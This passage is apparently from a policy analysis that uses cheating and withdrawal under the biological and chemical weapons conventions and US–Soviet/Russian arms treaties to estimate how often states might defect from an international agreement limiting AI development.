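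The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties in December 2025, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a summary from the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Counts for the Biological Weapons Convention differ slightly. The U.S. State Department gives 186 parties at the end of 2024. For the end of 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) gives 189 and SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, and the United States does not recognise the Palestinian accession. These differences do not affect any rate below.

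### The Soviet programme

The biological convention bans agents and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". Legality therefore depends largely on intent, since the same laboratory can work on a vaccine or a weapon. A party that suspects another may complain to the UN Security Council, where the most powerful parties hold vetoes. Only Russia has lodged such a complaint, against the United States in 2022, and the Council voted it down. In the late 1990s negotiators drafted a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. A new working group wrote draft text in 2025 but then deadlocked over procedure.

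The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that hold its official papers and register new members. The Soviet Union was already violating the treaty when it took effect in March 1975. In the early 1970s, around the time it signed, the Soviet leadership had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later put its staff at more than 30,000 and that of the whole programme, including military and agricultural institutes, at about 60,000. These are one insider's figures, but researchers who have studied the programme agree that it employed tens of thousands.

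Outsiders got their first public clue from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials said in 1980 that they suspected the facility, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the ban, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years. After the Soviet collapse he took a team to the city, and in 1994 they showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

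In January 1984 the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, with no visible effect in Moscow. Proof came from people who left the country. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the scale of the work. The British and American governments complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, and in January 1991 their experts visited several sites, where the Soviet hosts hid what they could. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the programme had existed. Alibek emigrated to the United States later that year.

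The length of the detection lag depends on what counts as discovery. Public suspicion came five years after the treaty took effect, a formal accusation after nine, an informed witness after 14 and a confession after 17. American intelligence may have known more than it published, but the Soviet Union still ran the largest biological weapons programme on record for well over a decade without penalty.

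Alibek gave mistrust of the Americans as a reason for the cheating. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues did not believe it and assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. After touring American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991, he concluded that the programme really had ended. Moscow had had no routine way to find this out in the sixteen years since the treaty took effect. His account is self-serving to some degree, because a man who helped build such a programme would prefer to remember it as a response to a threat. It also leaves out the institutes and generals whose budgets depended on the work. Still, if mistrust was even part of the motive, the lack of inspectors made cheating more attractive as well as easier.

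It is unclear whether the violation ever stopped. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years and Russia never opened its military institutes. The U.S. State Department concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and has continued it. It cites costly renovation at a military institute that once worked on weapons, a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme, and yearly Russian declarations of "nothing new to declare". A secretive state with a large defensive programme could also do each of these things, and the evidence that might show which explanation is right is classified. If the American assessment is right, the Soviet Union and then Russia have been in breach for more than fifty years.

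### Iraq and South Africa

Analysts often list Iraq and South Africa alongside the Soviet Union as violators of the Biological Weapons Convention, but only South Africa was bound by it throughout its weapons programme.

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. When it built its biological arsenal in the 1980s, it had at most a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, so the arsenal is a poor example of a party cheating. Iraq's conduct after ratifying is a better example. For four years it told UN inspectors that it had never had an offensive biological programme, and it kept its main production plant by passing it off as a civilian one.

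The Security Council, acting outside the treaty, had sent those inspectors and let them go almost anywhere, a power no disarmament treaty grants. They found that Iraq had imported far more biological supplies than its civilian laboratories could have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents for weapons. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq admitted much more. The inspectors had the plant demolished in 1996. The case is best recorded as a defection that began in 1991 and ended under compulsion about five years later.

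South Africa ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. In 1981 it started Project Coast, a secret military programme in chemical and biological weapons that ran until the last years of apartheid. South Africa was a party to the convention throughout, so this was a plain violation. The project was tiny compared with the Soviet programme, and much of it seems to have been meant for killing individual opponents of the government. American and British diplomats confronted Pretoria in 1994, about 13 years after the project began, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission heard public testimony in 1998. The officers in charge said the project's purpose was defensive, but much of the testimony contradicted them.

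The treaty's procedures exposed none of the three programmes. Outsiders learned of them through a laboratory accident, defectors, a lost war and the end of a regime.

### Washington's current list

In April 2025 the U.S. State Department found two parties in violation of the biological convention, Russia and North Korea, and reported concerns about China and Iran. That is 1.1% of 186 parties, or 2.2% if the concerns turn out to be justified. (American claims about "yellow rain" in the 1980s and about Iraq in 2003 are reasons to keep the two figures apart.)

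The public case against North Korea is short. The country joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987, declared in 1990 that it had nothing relevant to report and has filed nothing since. The US State Department asserts that North Korea has a national biological weapons programme, but its public evidence is mostly of technical capability, which many countries without weapons programmes also have.

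The State Department assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the treaty in November 1984, so if both dates are right, it was in violation for several years. Yet the department classes this as a concern rather than a violation, because it lacks the information to tell whether China ever dismantled the programme. It has also raised a newer concern about toxin research at military medical institutions. China says it has always stood for the complete prohibition of such weapons, and its yearly declarations have never mentioned a past programme. An estimate of past defections that accepts the department's account should count China as a defector, even though the department's own list does not.

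Iran shows how hard it is to judge compliance with a ban based on purpose. American officials define a biological weapons programme as an effort that a country's leaders have approved. They believe Iran's legitimate research would let it produce agents on demand, but do not know whether its leaders have ordered anyone to preserve that option. Even inspectors with full access to every Iranian laboratory might not be able to find out.

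The convention's parties exchange annual reports on their laboratories and past programmes as a political commitment. More than 110 of them, about 60%, reported in 2024. These reports are almost useless as a guide to cheating. China has filed every year since 1989 and Russia files regularly, while most of the seventy-odd governments that don't file are, as far as anyone knows, small states with no weapons programme to hide.

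As with Chinese nuclear testing, the finding can depend on the edition. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, compared the 2018 and 2019 editions and found that the biological chapter covered only Russia in the first and several countries in the second. No government's actions in the meantime explained the change. The rate of concern measured from the 2018 edition would have been about 0.5%.

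The overall violation rate is about 1%, but the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that sponsored the treaty, broke it from the day it took effect, which makes the rate among sponsors 33%. The sponsors correspond to the capable parties of an AI agreement. Three governments are too few to estimate how often such parties defect, so the Soviet case is better treated as proof that it can happen.

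### What the chemical inspectors achieved

A state that joins the chemical convention must declare its weapons and the plants that made them, then destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. Inspectors also routinely visit ordinary chemical companies whose activity exceeds certain thresholds. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory at short notice, and the other party cannot refuse. No party has ever demanded one. Governments seem to fear the precedent, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

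Measured by the weight of chemical agents destroyed, the treaty has been very successful. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes. Russia held more than half and finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, leaving no declared stockpile anywhere. According to an official account hosted by UNIDIR (2026), 14 states declared 97 production facilities and, by August 2025, had destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses.

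The destruction was late, however. The treaty allowed ten years, until April 2007, and extensions of up to five more. The United States, Russia and Libya all missed the final deadline in 2012, the United States by 11 years. For the United States and Russia, the two largest possessors, this was a technical violation, since neither was trying to keep its weapons. Burning old munitions safely proved slow and expensive, and local communities fought over how and where to do it. The other parties let the work continue but required extra reporting.

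Two governments had to correct their declarations. Albania told the OPCW in 2003 that it had found about 16 tonnes of communist-era agent in a bunker, and in 2007 it became the first country to finish destroying its stock. Nothing suggests that the governments after communism had hidden it on purpose. Libya's case was worse because the omission was deliberate. Muammar Gaddafi joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, while giving up his nuclear programme, and declared about 25 tonnes of agent. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities revealed a smaller stock that he had held back and that inspectors had not found in seven years of visits.

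### Syria

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Issues for Syria's Chemical Weapons and Nuclear Weapons Programs*, the Assad government's chemical programme dates from the 1970s. In August 2013 a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, a district outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the most widely quoted count. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the attack did not breach that treaty, but it did violate the 1925 Geneva Protocol, an older ban on using such weapons. Syria joined the convention that September to avert American air strikes and became bound by it on 14 October 2013.

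Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals at 26 locations. An international operation shipped the chemicals out in 2014 and destroyed them, and by 2016 the programme seemed to be over. Inspectors had doubted the declaration almost from the start. *Assad's chemical legacy*, an analysis by the Polish defence outlet Defence24, counts 26 issues that the OPCW has raised since 2014, of which only seven are settled. The government also went on using chemical weapons. By January 2026 OPCW investigators had published five reports that named the perpetrators of seven attacks in Syria, some by the government and at least one by Islamic State.

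So the detection lag in Syria was short, perhaps a year, and this is the best evidence in the record that inspectors see things outsiders miss. Correcting the violation took far longer. The other parties suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021, eight years after it joined. The missing weapons surfaced only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and a new government let the inspectors in. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, inspectors then had a list of more than 100 further suspect sites.

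Dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets were found in Syria in May 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria's envoy put the number above seventy. In June the new government added a production plant, two storage sites and more munitions to the old declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. On 9 July the other parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention restored Syria's rights. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction on Syrian soil since 2014. Defence24 notes that the bombs were empty casings, so their destruction mattered more politically than militarily. In early November a team found what is probably equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة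 الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

Nobody yet knows how much Assad kept, but the 19 open issues may involve substantial quantities. Some of the attacks required no hidden stockpile because they used chlorine, which any country may hold for civilian purposes.

### Russia, and the accusation against Sudan

According to the British government, Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. The attack led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to him. The government also says a Novichok agent poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. It repeated these charges in November 2026 in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference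 of the States Parties*, which added that Russia had "highly likely" killed Navalny with a different toxin in 2024. OPCW laboratories confirmed which agent poisoned the victims in Salisbury, but the organisation did not say who had used it.

The OPCW has found evidence that riot control agents such as tear gas have been used repeatedly at the front in Ukraine. The convention allows police to use these agents but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. The United States (2025) went further, accusing Russia of using chloropicrin, which it classes as a chemical weapon. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *weapons of mass destruction overview*, Dutch and German intelligence agencies believe that Russia is using a widening range of chemicals. Ukraine published its own investigation in November 2026. Britain has asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, but the OPCW has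 not yet done so.

Russia's representative called the accusations a groundless smear campaign in November 2026 and accused Ukraine of using the same chemicals, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Most other parties seem unpersuaded. That month Russia failed for the fourth year running to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*. The vote does not prove a Russian violation, but the case for one is much stronger than the American case over biological weapons, because foreign laboratories have examined the victims and the munitions.

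The evidence against Sudan is much thinner. In *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons*, Bruce (2025) announced for the State Department that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. Sudan set up a committee to investigate, and in November 2026 Britain was still asking Sudan for the results. Until the OPCW or another independent body reports, Sudan is best treated as a compliance concern, despite the US announcement.

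### The rates side by side

The table leaves out late destruction of chemical weapons and the stockpile found in a forgotten bunker in Albania. The US government also lists Burma and Iran as non-compliant with the Chemical Weapons Convention, mainly because of incomplete declarations.

| Way of counting | Biological convention | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that Washington currently finds in violation | 2 of 186 (1.1%) | 5 of 193 (2.6%) |
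| Governments that defected at any time while bound | 4 of 189 (2.1%) | 3 of 193 (1.6%) |
| The same defections per party-year | 0.04–0.05% a year | 0.05–0.06% a year |
| The same defections among parties with a past programme | 4 of 9 (44%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

The four biological defectors are the Soviet Union (with Russia as its successor), North Korea, South Africa and Iraq. The three chemical defectors are Libya, Syria and Russia. Dropping Iraq, whose classification is the most debatable, or adding China would move the biological figure by half a percentage point. The biological convention has accumulated an estimated 7,300 to 9,800 party-years, using the same method as for the NPT. The chemical convention gained members much faster, so a fair range for it is 5,100 to 5,700.

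The last row needs more care because the biological group is harder to define. The 14 chemical parties are those that declared production plants, a fairly well-defined group. The nine biological ones are the United States, Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union, China, Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. Each had an offensive programme at some point after 1945, according to its own admission, good historical evidence or an American assessment. South Africa is on the list only because someone exposed its cheating, and a state that cheated undetected would be missing. This makes the 44% too high or too low by an amount nobody can calculate. Even without this bias, the 95% intervals overlap heavily, at about 14% to 79% for the biological parties and 5% to 51% for the chemical ones.

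The two bans and the NPT have similar annual rates of known defection, each around one per 2,000 party-years. This similarity doesn't show that inspectors make no difference. Inspectors expose some violations, as they did in Syria, so a well-inspected treaty can look worse than a poorly inspected one. There are also so few cases that one more or one fewer hidden programme would change the ranking.

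### How much the inspectors explain

Russia allows the clearest comparison because it belongs to both conventions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and destroyed it under inspection, though if the British are right, it also kept a secret capability suited to assassinations. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, it declared no stocks, destroyed nothing that anyone could verify and, if the Americans are right, kept the core of a programme that had employed tens of thousands of people. Russia apparently cheated on both treaties, but on a far smaller scale where inspectors were present.

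North Korea joined the biological convention, whose obligations nobody could check, but has never joined the chemical one, which has inspectors. Syria stayed out of the chemical convention until it was threatened with air strikes. Inspections may therefore deter some would-be cheats from joining, which lowers the violation rate among members without making the world any safer.

The Soviet Union, North Korea and (by the American account) China all had active biological weapons programmes when the biological convention became binding on them, and none is known to have ended its programme because of the treaty. Iraq had one too, and inspectors with extraordinary powers in the defeated country ended it, but they needed four years to get Iraq's first admission.

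The most common rival explanation is that chemical weapons were not worth keeping. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) mentions a general view that they have little military utility and pose too high a risk to civilians. Armies with protective suits can fight through a chemical attack, and a nuclear power has a more frightening deterrent. On this view, the great powers gave up weapons they no longer wanted, and the inspectors made little difference. The history partly supports this. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the convention took effect, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop production and cut their stocks. Syria also fits, since it cheated during a war against rebels and civilians who had no protection, and chemical weapons are useful against such targets.

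Military value does not explain the Soviet biological programme well. American officials thought biological weapons were of so little use that the United States gave them up unilaterally, and partly for that reason they accepted a treaty that nobody could verify. Soviet leaders built an industry to produce them. The value a particular government sees in a banned technology predicts whether it will cheat, and its rivals can badly misjudge that value.

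The negotiations also took place in very different times. The biological convention dates from the middle of the Cold War, when Moscow refused foreign inspectors on its soil as a matter of principle. By the time diplomats finished the chemical convention, the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia wanted Western money, some of which paid for destroying the weapons. Russia was briefly cooperative and might have destroyed its stocks even under much weaker inspections. Its later conduct, as relations soured, also fits this explanation.

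The third rival explanation concerns the weapons themselves. Thousands of tonnes of chemical munitions fill depots that satellites can see, whereas a biological programme can sit inside a vaccine plant and rebuild its stocks from very little. The chemical convention may have inspectors partly because its subject is easy to inspect, so part of what looks like the inspectors' achievement belongs to the object they were inspecting. (Which of the two an AI training run more closely resembles is a separate question.)

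Inspectors probably did a lot to limit what a cheat could hide and to give early warning in Syria, but the evidence that they deterred any determined government from cheating is weak. How much that matters depends on the harm a small hidden remnant can do. Libya's leftover stock threatened few people, Russia's nerve agents have killed individuals, and the Soviet biological programme might have killed millions.

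Detection also did little by itself to end violations. The Soviet Union faced no sanctions under the biological treaty after the 1984 accusation, and Russia remains a full member of the OPCW even though its forces are accused of breaking the chemical convention. No party has ever withdrawn from either ban, and violators have remained members while denying their violations. South Africa, Libya and Syria fully disclosed their programs only after a change of regime, and Iraq did so under foreign inspectors after losing a war.

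## Arms treaties between rival great powers: cheating and withdrawal

Two or three great powers would matter most in an AI agreement, and treaties among such powers have a much worse record than the bans with 190 members. The table covers the main great-power treaties since the First World War. Each side usually accused the other of violations, and no neutral body ever ruled on the accusations.

| Treaty | In force between the rivals | Central limits, and whether they held | Charges on each side | How it ended |
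|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles disarmament clauses | 1920–1935 | German army of 100,000 men with no tanks, submarines or air force. Broken secretly in the 1920s, openly from 1935 | Allies: hidden training and arms. Germany: the victors had not disarmed either | Germany repudiated the clauses in March 1935 |
| Washington and London naval treaties | 1923–1936 | Total battleship tonnage and size of each ship. Totals mostly held, but Japan and Italy built oversized cruisers | United States: Japan was fortifying Pacific islands. Japan: its smaller quota was unfair | Japan gave notice in December 1934 |
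| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Numbers of long-range missile launchers. Held, apart from some late Soviet dismantling | United States: concealment. Soviet Union: covers over American silos | Expired, though both sides kept to it informally |
| SALT II | Never in force, observed 1979–1986 | Numbers of missile launchers and bombers. Roughly held until 1986 | United States: a second new missile type, encrypted test signals. Soviet Union: new American missiles in Europe | United States dropped its restraint in May 1986 |
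| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | No nationwide missile defence. Held, but the Soviet Union broke the rule on radars | United States: Krasnoyarsk. Soviet Union: radars in Greenland and Britain | United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Russia broke it with the 9M729 | United States: the 9M729. Russia: target missiles, armed drones, launchers in Romania | United States withdrew |
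| START | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads each. Held | Both: disputes over inspections and data | Expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads each. Held, or nearly | United States: halted inspections. Russia: unverifiable conversion of bombers and launchers | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | 1992–2023 | Tanks, artillery and aircraft. Mostly held until 2007, unclear afterwards | United States: unlawful suspension, troops in neighbouring states. Russia: NATO had outgrown its limits | Russia withdrew, and NATO members then suspended it |
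| Open Skies | 2002–2020 | A duty to admit unarmed observation flights. Mostly honoured | United States: restricted flights near Georgia and over Kaliningrad. Russia: restricted flights over Alaska and Hawaii | United States withdrew, then Russia. Others remain |

Versailles differs from the other treaties because the victors imposed it. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study for a hawkish American think tank, conclude that governments are more likely to break agreements they were forced to accept. Weimar Germany cheated even though it was a democracy. It halted almost all inspections in 1923, after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, and only the threat of further occupation had much effect on its behaviour. By 1927 Britain and France had tired of enforcing the disarmament clauses. This case should carry little weight in estimating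 the risk of defection from a freely negotiated AI agreement, but more if the great powers force an agreement on a reluctant state.

The naval treaties had no inspectors, but countries kept to their battleship totals for over a decade. Battleships took years to build, in shipyards where foreigners could see them. The cheating was on the exact weight of cruisers, which was easy to misreport. Japan then withdrew lawfully. In 1937, with the limits gone, it laid down the *Yamato*, which at more than 60,000 tons was far above the old 35,000-ton ceiling.

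### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty let each superpower defend only two sites against missiles, a limit cut to one in 1974. The reasoning was that if both countries stayed vulnerable to retaliation, neither would be tempted to strike first. A nationwide defence would have needed large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many warheads at once. These radars take five to seven years to build, so the negotiators expected them to be the first visible sign of a secret defence. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's edge, facing outward.

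In 1979 the Soviet leadership reportedly decided to build a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The site was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and the radar faced north-east, across Soviet territory. Former Soviet officials later said that they had first chosen Norilsk, in the far north, where the radar would have been legal, but permafrost made building there too expensive. They knew that the new site broke the treaty and doubted that Washington would consider it more than a technical violation.

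American estimates put the start of construction in 1981 or 1982. An American satellite found the site in July 1983, one or two years after construction began and about four years after the decision. The Soviets could not have hidden the receiver building, which grew to about 80 metres high. American intelligence probably missed it earlier because it had little reason to search that region.

The United States raised the radar a few months later in the treaty's joint commission, where the Soviet delegation said it was for tracking satellites, which few people believed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* pointed out in 1985 that its orientation was ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early warning but of little use for tracking satellites. The United States called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984, a violation in 1985, and a "significant violation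 of a central element" of the treaty in 1988.

Mikhail Gorbachev's government tried several ways of saving the radar. From 1985 it offered to stop construction if the United States stopped modernising its own radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England. It called those radars illegal because they were not on the edge of American territory. Washington replied that both sites predated the treaty and that the treaty allowed their modernisation. In May 1988 Gorbachev offered to remove the equipment but keep the buildings if both sides promised not to leave the treaty. That September he proposed turning the site into a centre for international cooperation in space. The Americans insisted on complete dismantling each time, and in September 1989 he agreed to it without conditions. His government admitted a violation a month later.

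The dispute had lasted six years, and demolition took several more. In 1992 the United States agreed in principle that Russia could turn what was left into a furniture factory.

Pentagon officials thought the site of the Krasnoyarsk radar was ideal for directing a nationwide missile defence. But the CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar was mainly for detecting and tracking missiles, and members of Congress who visited in 1987 found it poorly suited to directing a defence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the job legally. On that evidence, the Soviet Union broke a rule meant to protect the treaty's central limit, probably to save money, but did not break the limit itself. I would count this as a violation in any table, but as a defection only in tables that hold states to a stricter standard.

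Koch and colleagues credit American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. Gorbachev's wish may have been the main cause, because the United States never threatened much. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing.

### The 9M729 missile

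The INF Treaty worked well at first. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles in three years while each other's inspectors watched. Inspection rights ended ten years later, in 2001, though the ban had no end date. Russia was therefore still bound by the treaty but no longer inspected when, by American accounts, it began to develop the 9M729 missile in the mid-2000s.

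The INF Treaty allowed a party to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or submarines. Russia used this exception, according to the American intelligence chief Dan Coats, as reported in The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018). It flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. Neither kind of test looked like a clear breach, but together they gave Russia a road-mobile missile of banned range. American analysts could see this only after establishing that both launchers had fired the same missile.

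The United States complained privately to Russia in May 2013 and publicly found it in violation of the INF Treaty in July 2014, but talks in Moscow that September settled nothing, according to *Russia's Compliance with the INF Treaty* (Woolf, 2014). The treaty's commission met about the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017, also without result. Until late November 2017 the United States would not publicly name the missile, perhaps to protect its sources, which made it easier for Russia to claim ignorance. By then Russia had begun to deploy the missile.

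Russia then conceded that the missile existed but denied that it broke the treaty. In January 2019 the defence ministry displayed a launch canister to journalists near Moscow and gave the range as 480 kilometres, just under the limit. A technical analysis, *The Moratorium That Was None*, concludes that the missile exceeds the limit by a wide margin. Ukrainian officials said in late 2025 that Russia had fired 9M729s at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

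Moscow had in turn accused the United States of using target missiles with banned ranges in missile defence tests, flying armed drones that Russia considered cruise missiles, and installing launchers in Romania of a type that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The treaty has an exception that covers the target missiles. Drones return to base, so they don't fit the treaty's definition of a missile well. The charge about the launchers is the strongest. American officials said that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire anything but interceptors, but Russia had no right to inspect it. When the United States tested a ground-launched Tomahawk in August 2019, just after the treaty ended, it used a launcher of the same family. This doesn't show that the Romanian site ever broke the treaty, but it makes Russia's concern seem more credible.

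The dispute lasted a little over six years, about as long as the one over Krasnoyarsk, but this time Moscow did not repair the breach. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Russia then claimed to be observing a moratorium on missiles of the kind the treaty had banned, which it dropped on 4 August 2025. The Krasnoyarsk radar was unfinished, and giving it up was easy for a government that wanted Western goodwill. The 9M729 was finished, and Russia valued it. According to Ford, Moscow had also been open since at least 2004 about wanting to change or end the treaty, and a party that wants to be rid of an agreement has little reason to repair a breach.

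### Breaking the limit and shutting out the inspectors

New START shows why an estimator should record breaches of a treaty's limits separately from breaches of its verification rules. The treaty capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, allowed each up to 18 on-site inspections a year, and required regular data exchanges. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, and on 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was "suspending" its participation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but it stopped inspections, data exchanges and meetings of the joint commission. The State Department called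 the suspension "legally invalid" because the treaty had no provision for one, and then stopped sending its own twice-yearly data.

Russia clearly broke its inspection duties, but it is less certain whether it also broke the warhead limit. The State Department reported in early 2024 that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2023, and that it could not determine whether Russia had complied all year. A few warheads above 1,550 make no military difference. Losing the information from inspections is more serious, and the loss grows with time. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile.

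The CFE Treaty went the same way after Russia's suspension in 2007, when outsiders could no longer check its holdings as the treaty intended.

For an AI agreement, the equivalent would be a government that turns inspectors away from its data centres but promises that no training run exceeds the cap. That would be worse than a technical violation but short of defection. Some governments that shut out inspectors had a great deal to hide (Germany in 1923, North Korea in the 1990s), but at least one, Russia in 2023, seems to have stayed near its limit. I'd treat a halt to inspections as strong evidence that the risk of defection has risen, and as defection itself only if the other parties cannot restore access within the time a secret project would need.

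### Does Moscow cheat habitually?

By 1985 the US government claimed in official reports to have found nine cases of Soviet arms control violations. Ford's list of more recent violations by Russia includes the INF, CFE and Open Skies treaties and the Vienna Document, a set of political commitments to announce military exercises. Russia has avoided announcing exercises of as many as 100,000 troops by calling them "snap" drills, which implies that the troops had no advance notice. The largest breach of all was the Soviet biological weapons programme. Koch and colleagues think that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheat because they are secretive and unaccountable. But they acknowledge that they chose their four cases because someone had cheated, so these cases cannot show how often cheating happens.

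The other view is that Moscow tested the limits of treaties but mostly complied with their most important terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) described most American accusations as legal and technical issues "at the fringes" of the treaties, and said that the Soviets were exploiting loopholes, as they always had. The best evidence for this view came later from Ford, a critic of Russia, who calls its record on long-range nuclear arms a "success story".

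The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar embarrassed both sides. The Federation had treated it as a question of how to interpret Soviet intent, which the Soviet Union settled five years later by admitting the violation. The Reagan administration had warned from 1985 that the Soviet Union might be preparing a defence of its whole territory, but the Soviet Union never built one.

The two views are more compatible than their advocates suggest. Moscow kept to limits on silos, submarines and bombers, which American satellites could count and the United States could have matched if Russia had built more. It cheated where it expected a mild response, where nobody could look, or where it wanted the weapon more than the treaty. Its clean record on nuclear arms is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Russia's arsenal was also shrinking in the 1990s and 2000s for lack of money, so the limits were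 easy to keep in those years. An AI cap would be much harder to keep for a government that believed its rival was close to a decisive lead.

### Leaving by notice

Most treaties in the table let a party withdraw, usually after six months' notice, if it decided for itself that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. It wanted to build a defence against missiles from countries such as North Korea, which the treaty forbade, and it did not accuse Russia of cheating. It had interceptors in Alaska by 2004. The withdrawal was lawful but also a defection, like Japan's exit from the naval treaties. The day after it took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that had never entered into force.

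The United States left the INF Treaty partly because of Russia's breach and partly because it wanted missiles of the banned range to counter China, which the treaty did not bind. It left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020, citing Russian limits on flights. Open Skies did not limit weapons, so leaving it did not free the United States to build anything new, and it ended a form of mutual inspection. Russia left in December 2021.

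Domestic politics seems to explain a good part of this. All three exits, and the American departure from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, came under Republican presidents who doubted that such treaties served the country. Joe Biden extended New START for five years within two weeks of taking office in January 2021, two days before it would have expired. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, tested whether a treaty's design explains why states sign agreements and then fail to ratify them. Across 128 agreements, neither the intrusiveness of inspections nor the number of parties had a statistically significant effect, and they infer that domestic politics is the likelier cause. Their study is about joining treaties rather than leaving them, so it is only suggestive here. Still, an AI agreement meant to last twenty years would have to survive five American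 presidential elections.

The data behind that study come from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, whose database covers agreements since 1817. The centre's *AMC Data* includes a chart of cumulative treaty withdrawals. A cumulative total can only rise, so estimating a withdrawal rate requires dividing it by party-years.

### Letting a treaty run out

A treaty can end without any party defecting, as START did when it expired on 5 December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect fourteen months later, and there were no inspections in between.

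New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had already used. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. On the eve of expiry Russia complained that Washington had "ignored" its offers, according to a headline collected by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw of the State Department denied that there was any "gentleman's agreement" to keep observing the limits. "We are no longer bound", he said, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. He objected that the treaty had left out China and all shorter-range nuclear weapons.

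Expiry should therefore not count as defection when estimating the defection rate, but the unprotected years that follow still reduce the total risk a treaty removes. A halt on dangerous AI training that lapses after fifteen years removes little of the risk that arises in year sixteen.

### How often, and by whom

SALT II never took effect. The other nine treaties in the table no longer bind the rivals they were written for, but they reached that point in different ways.

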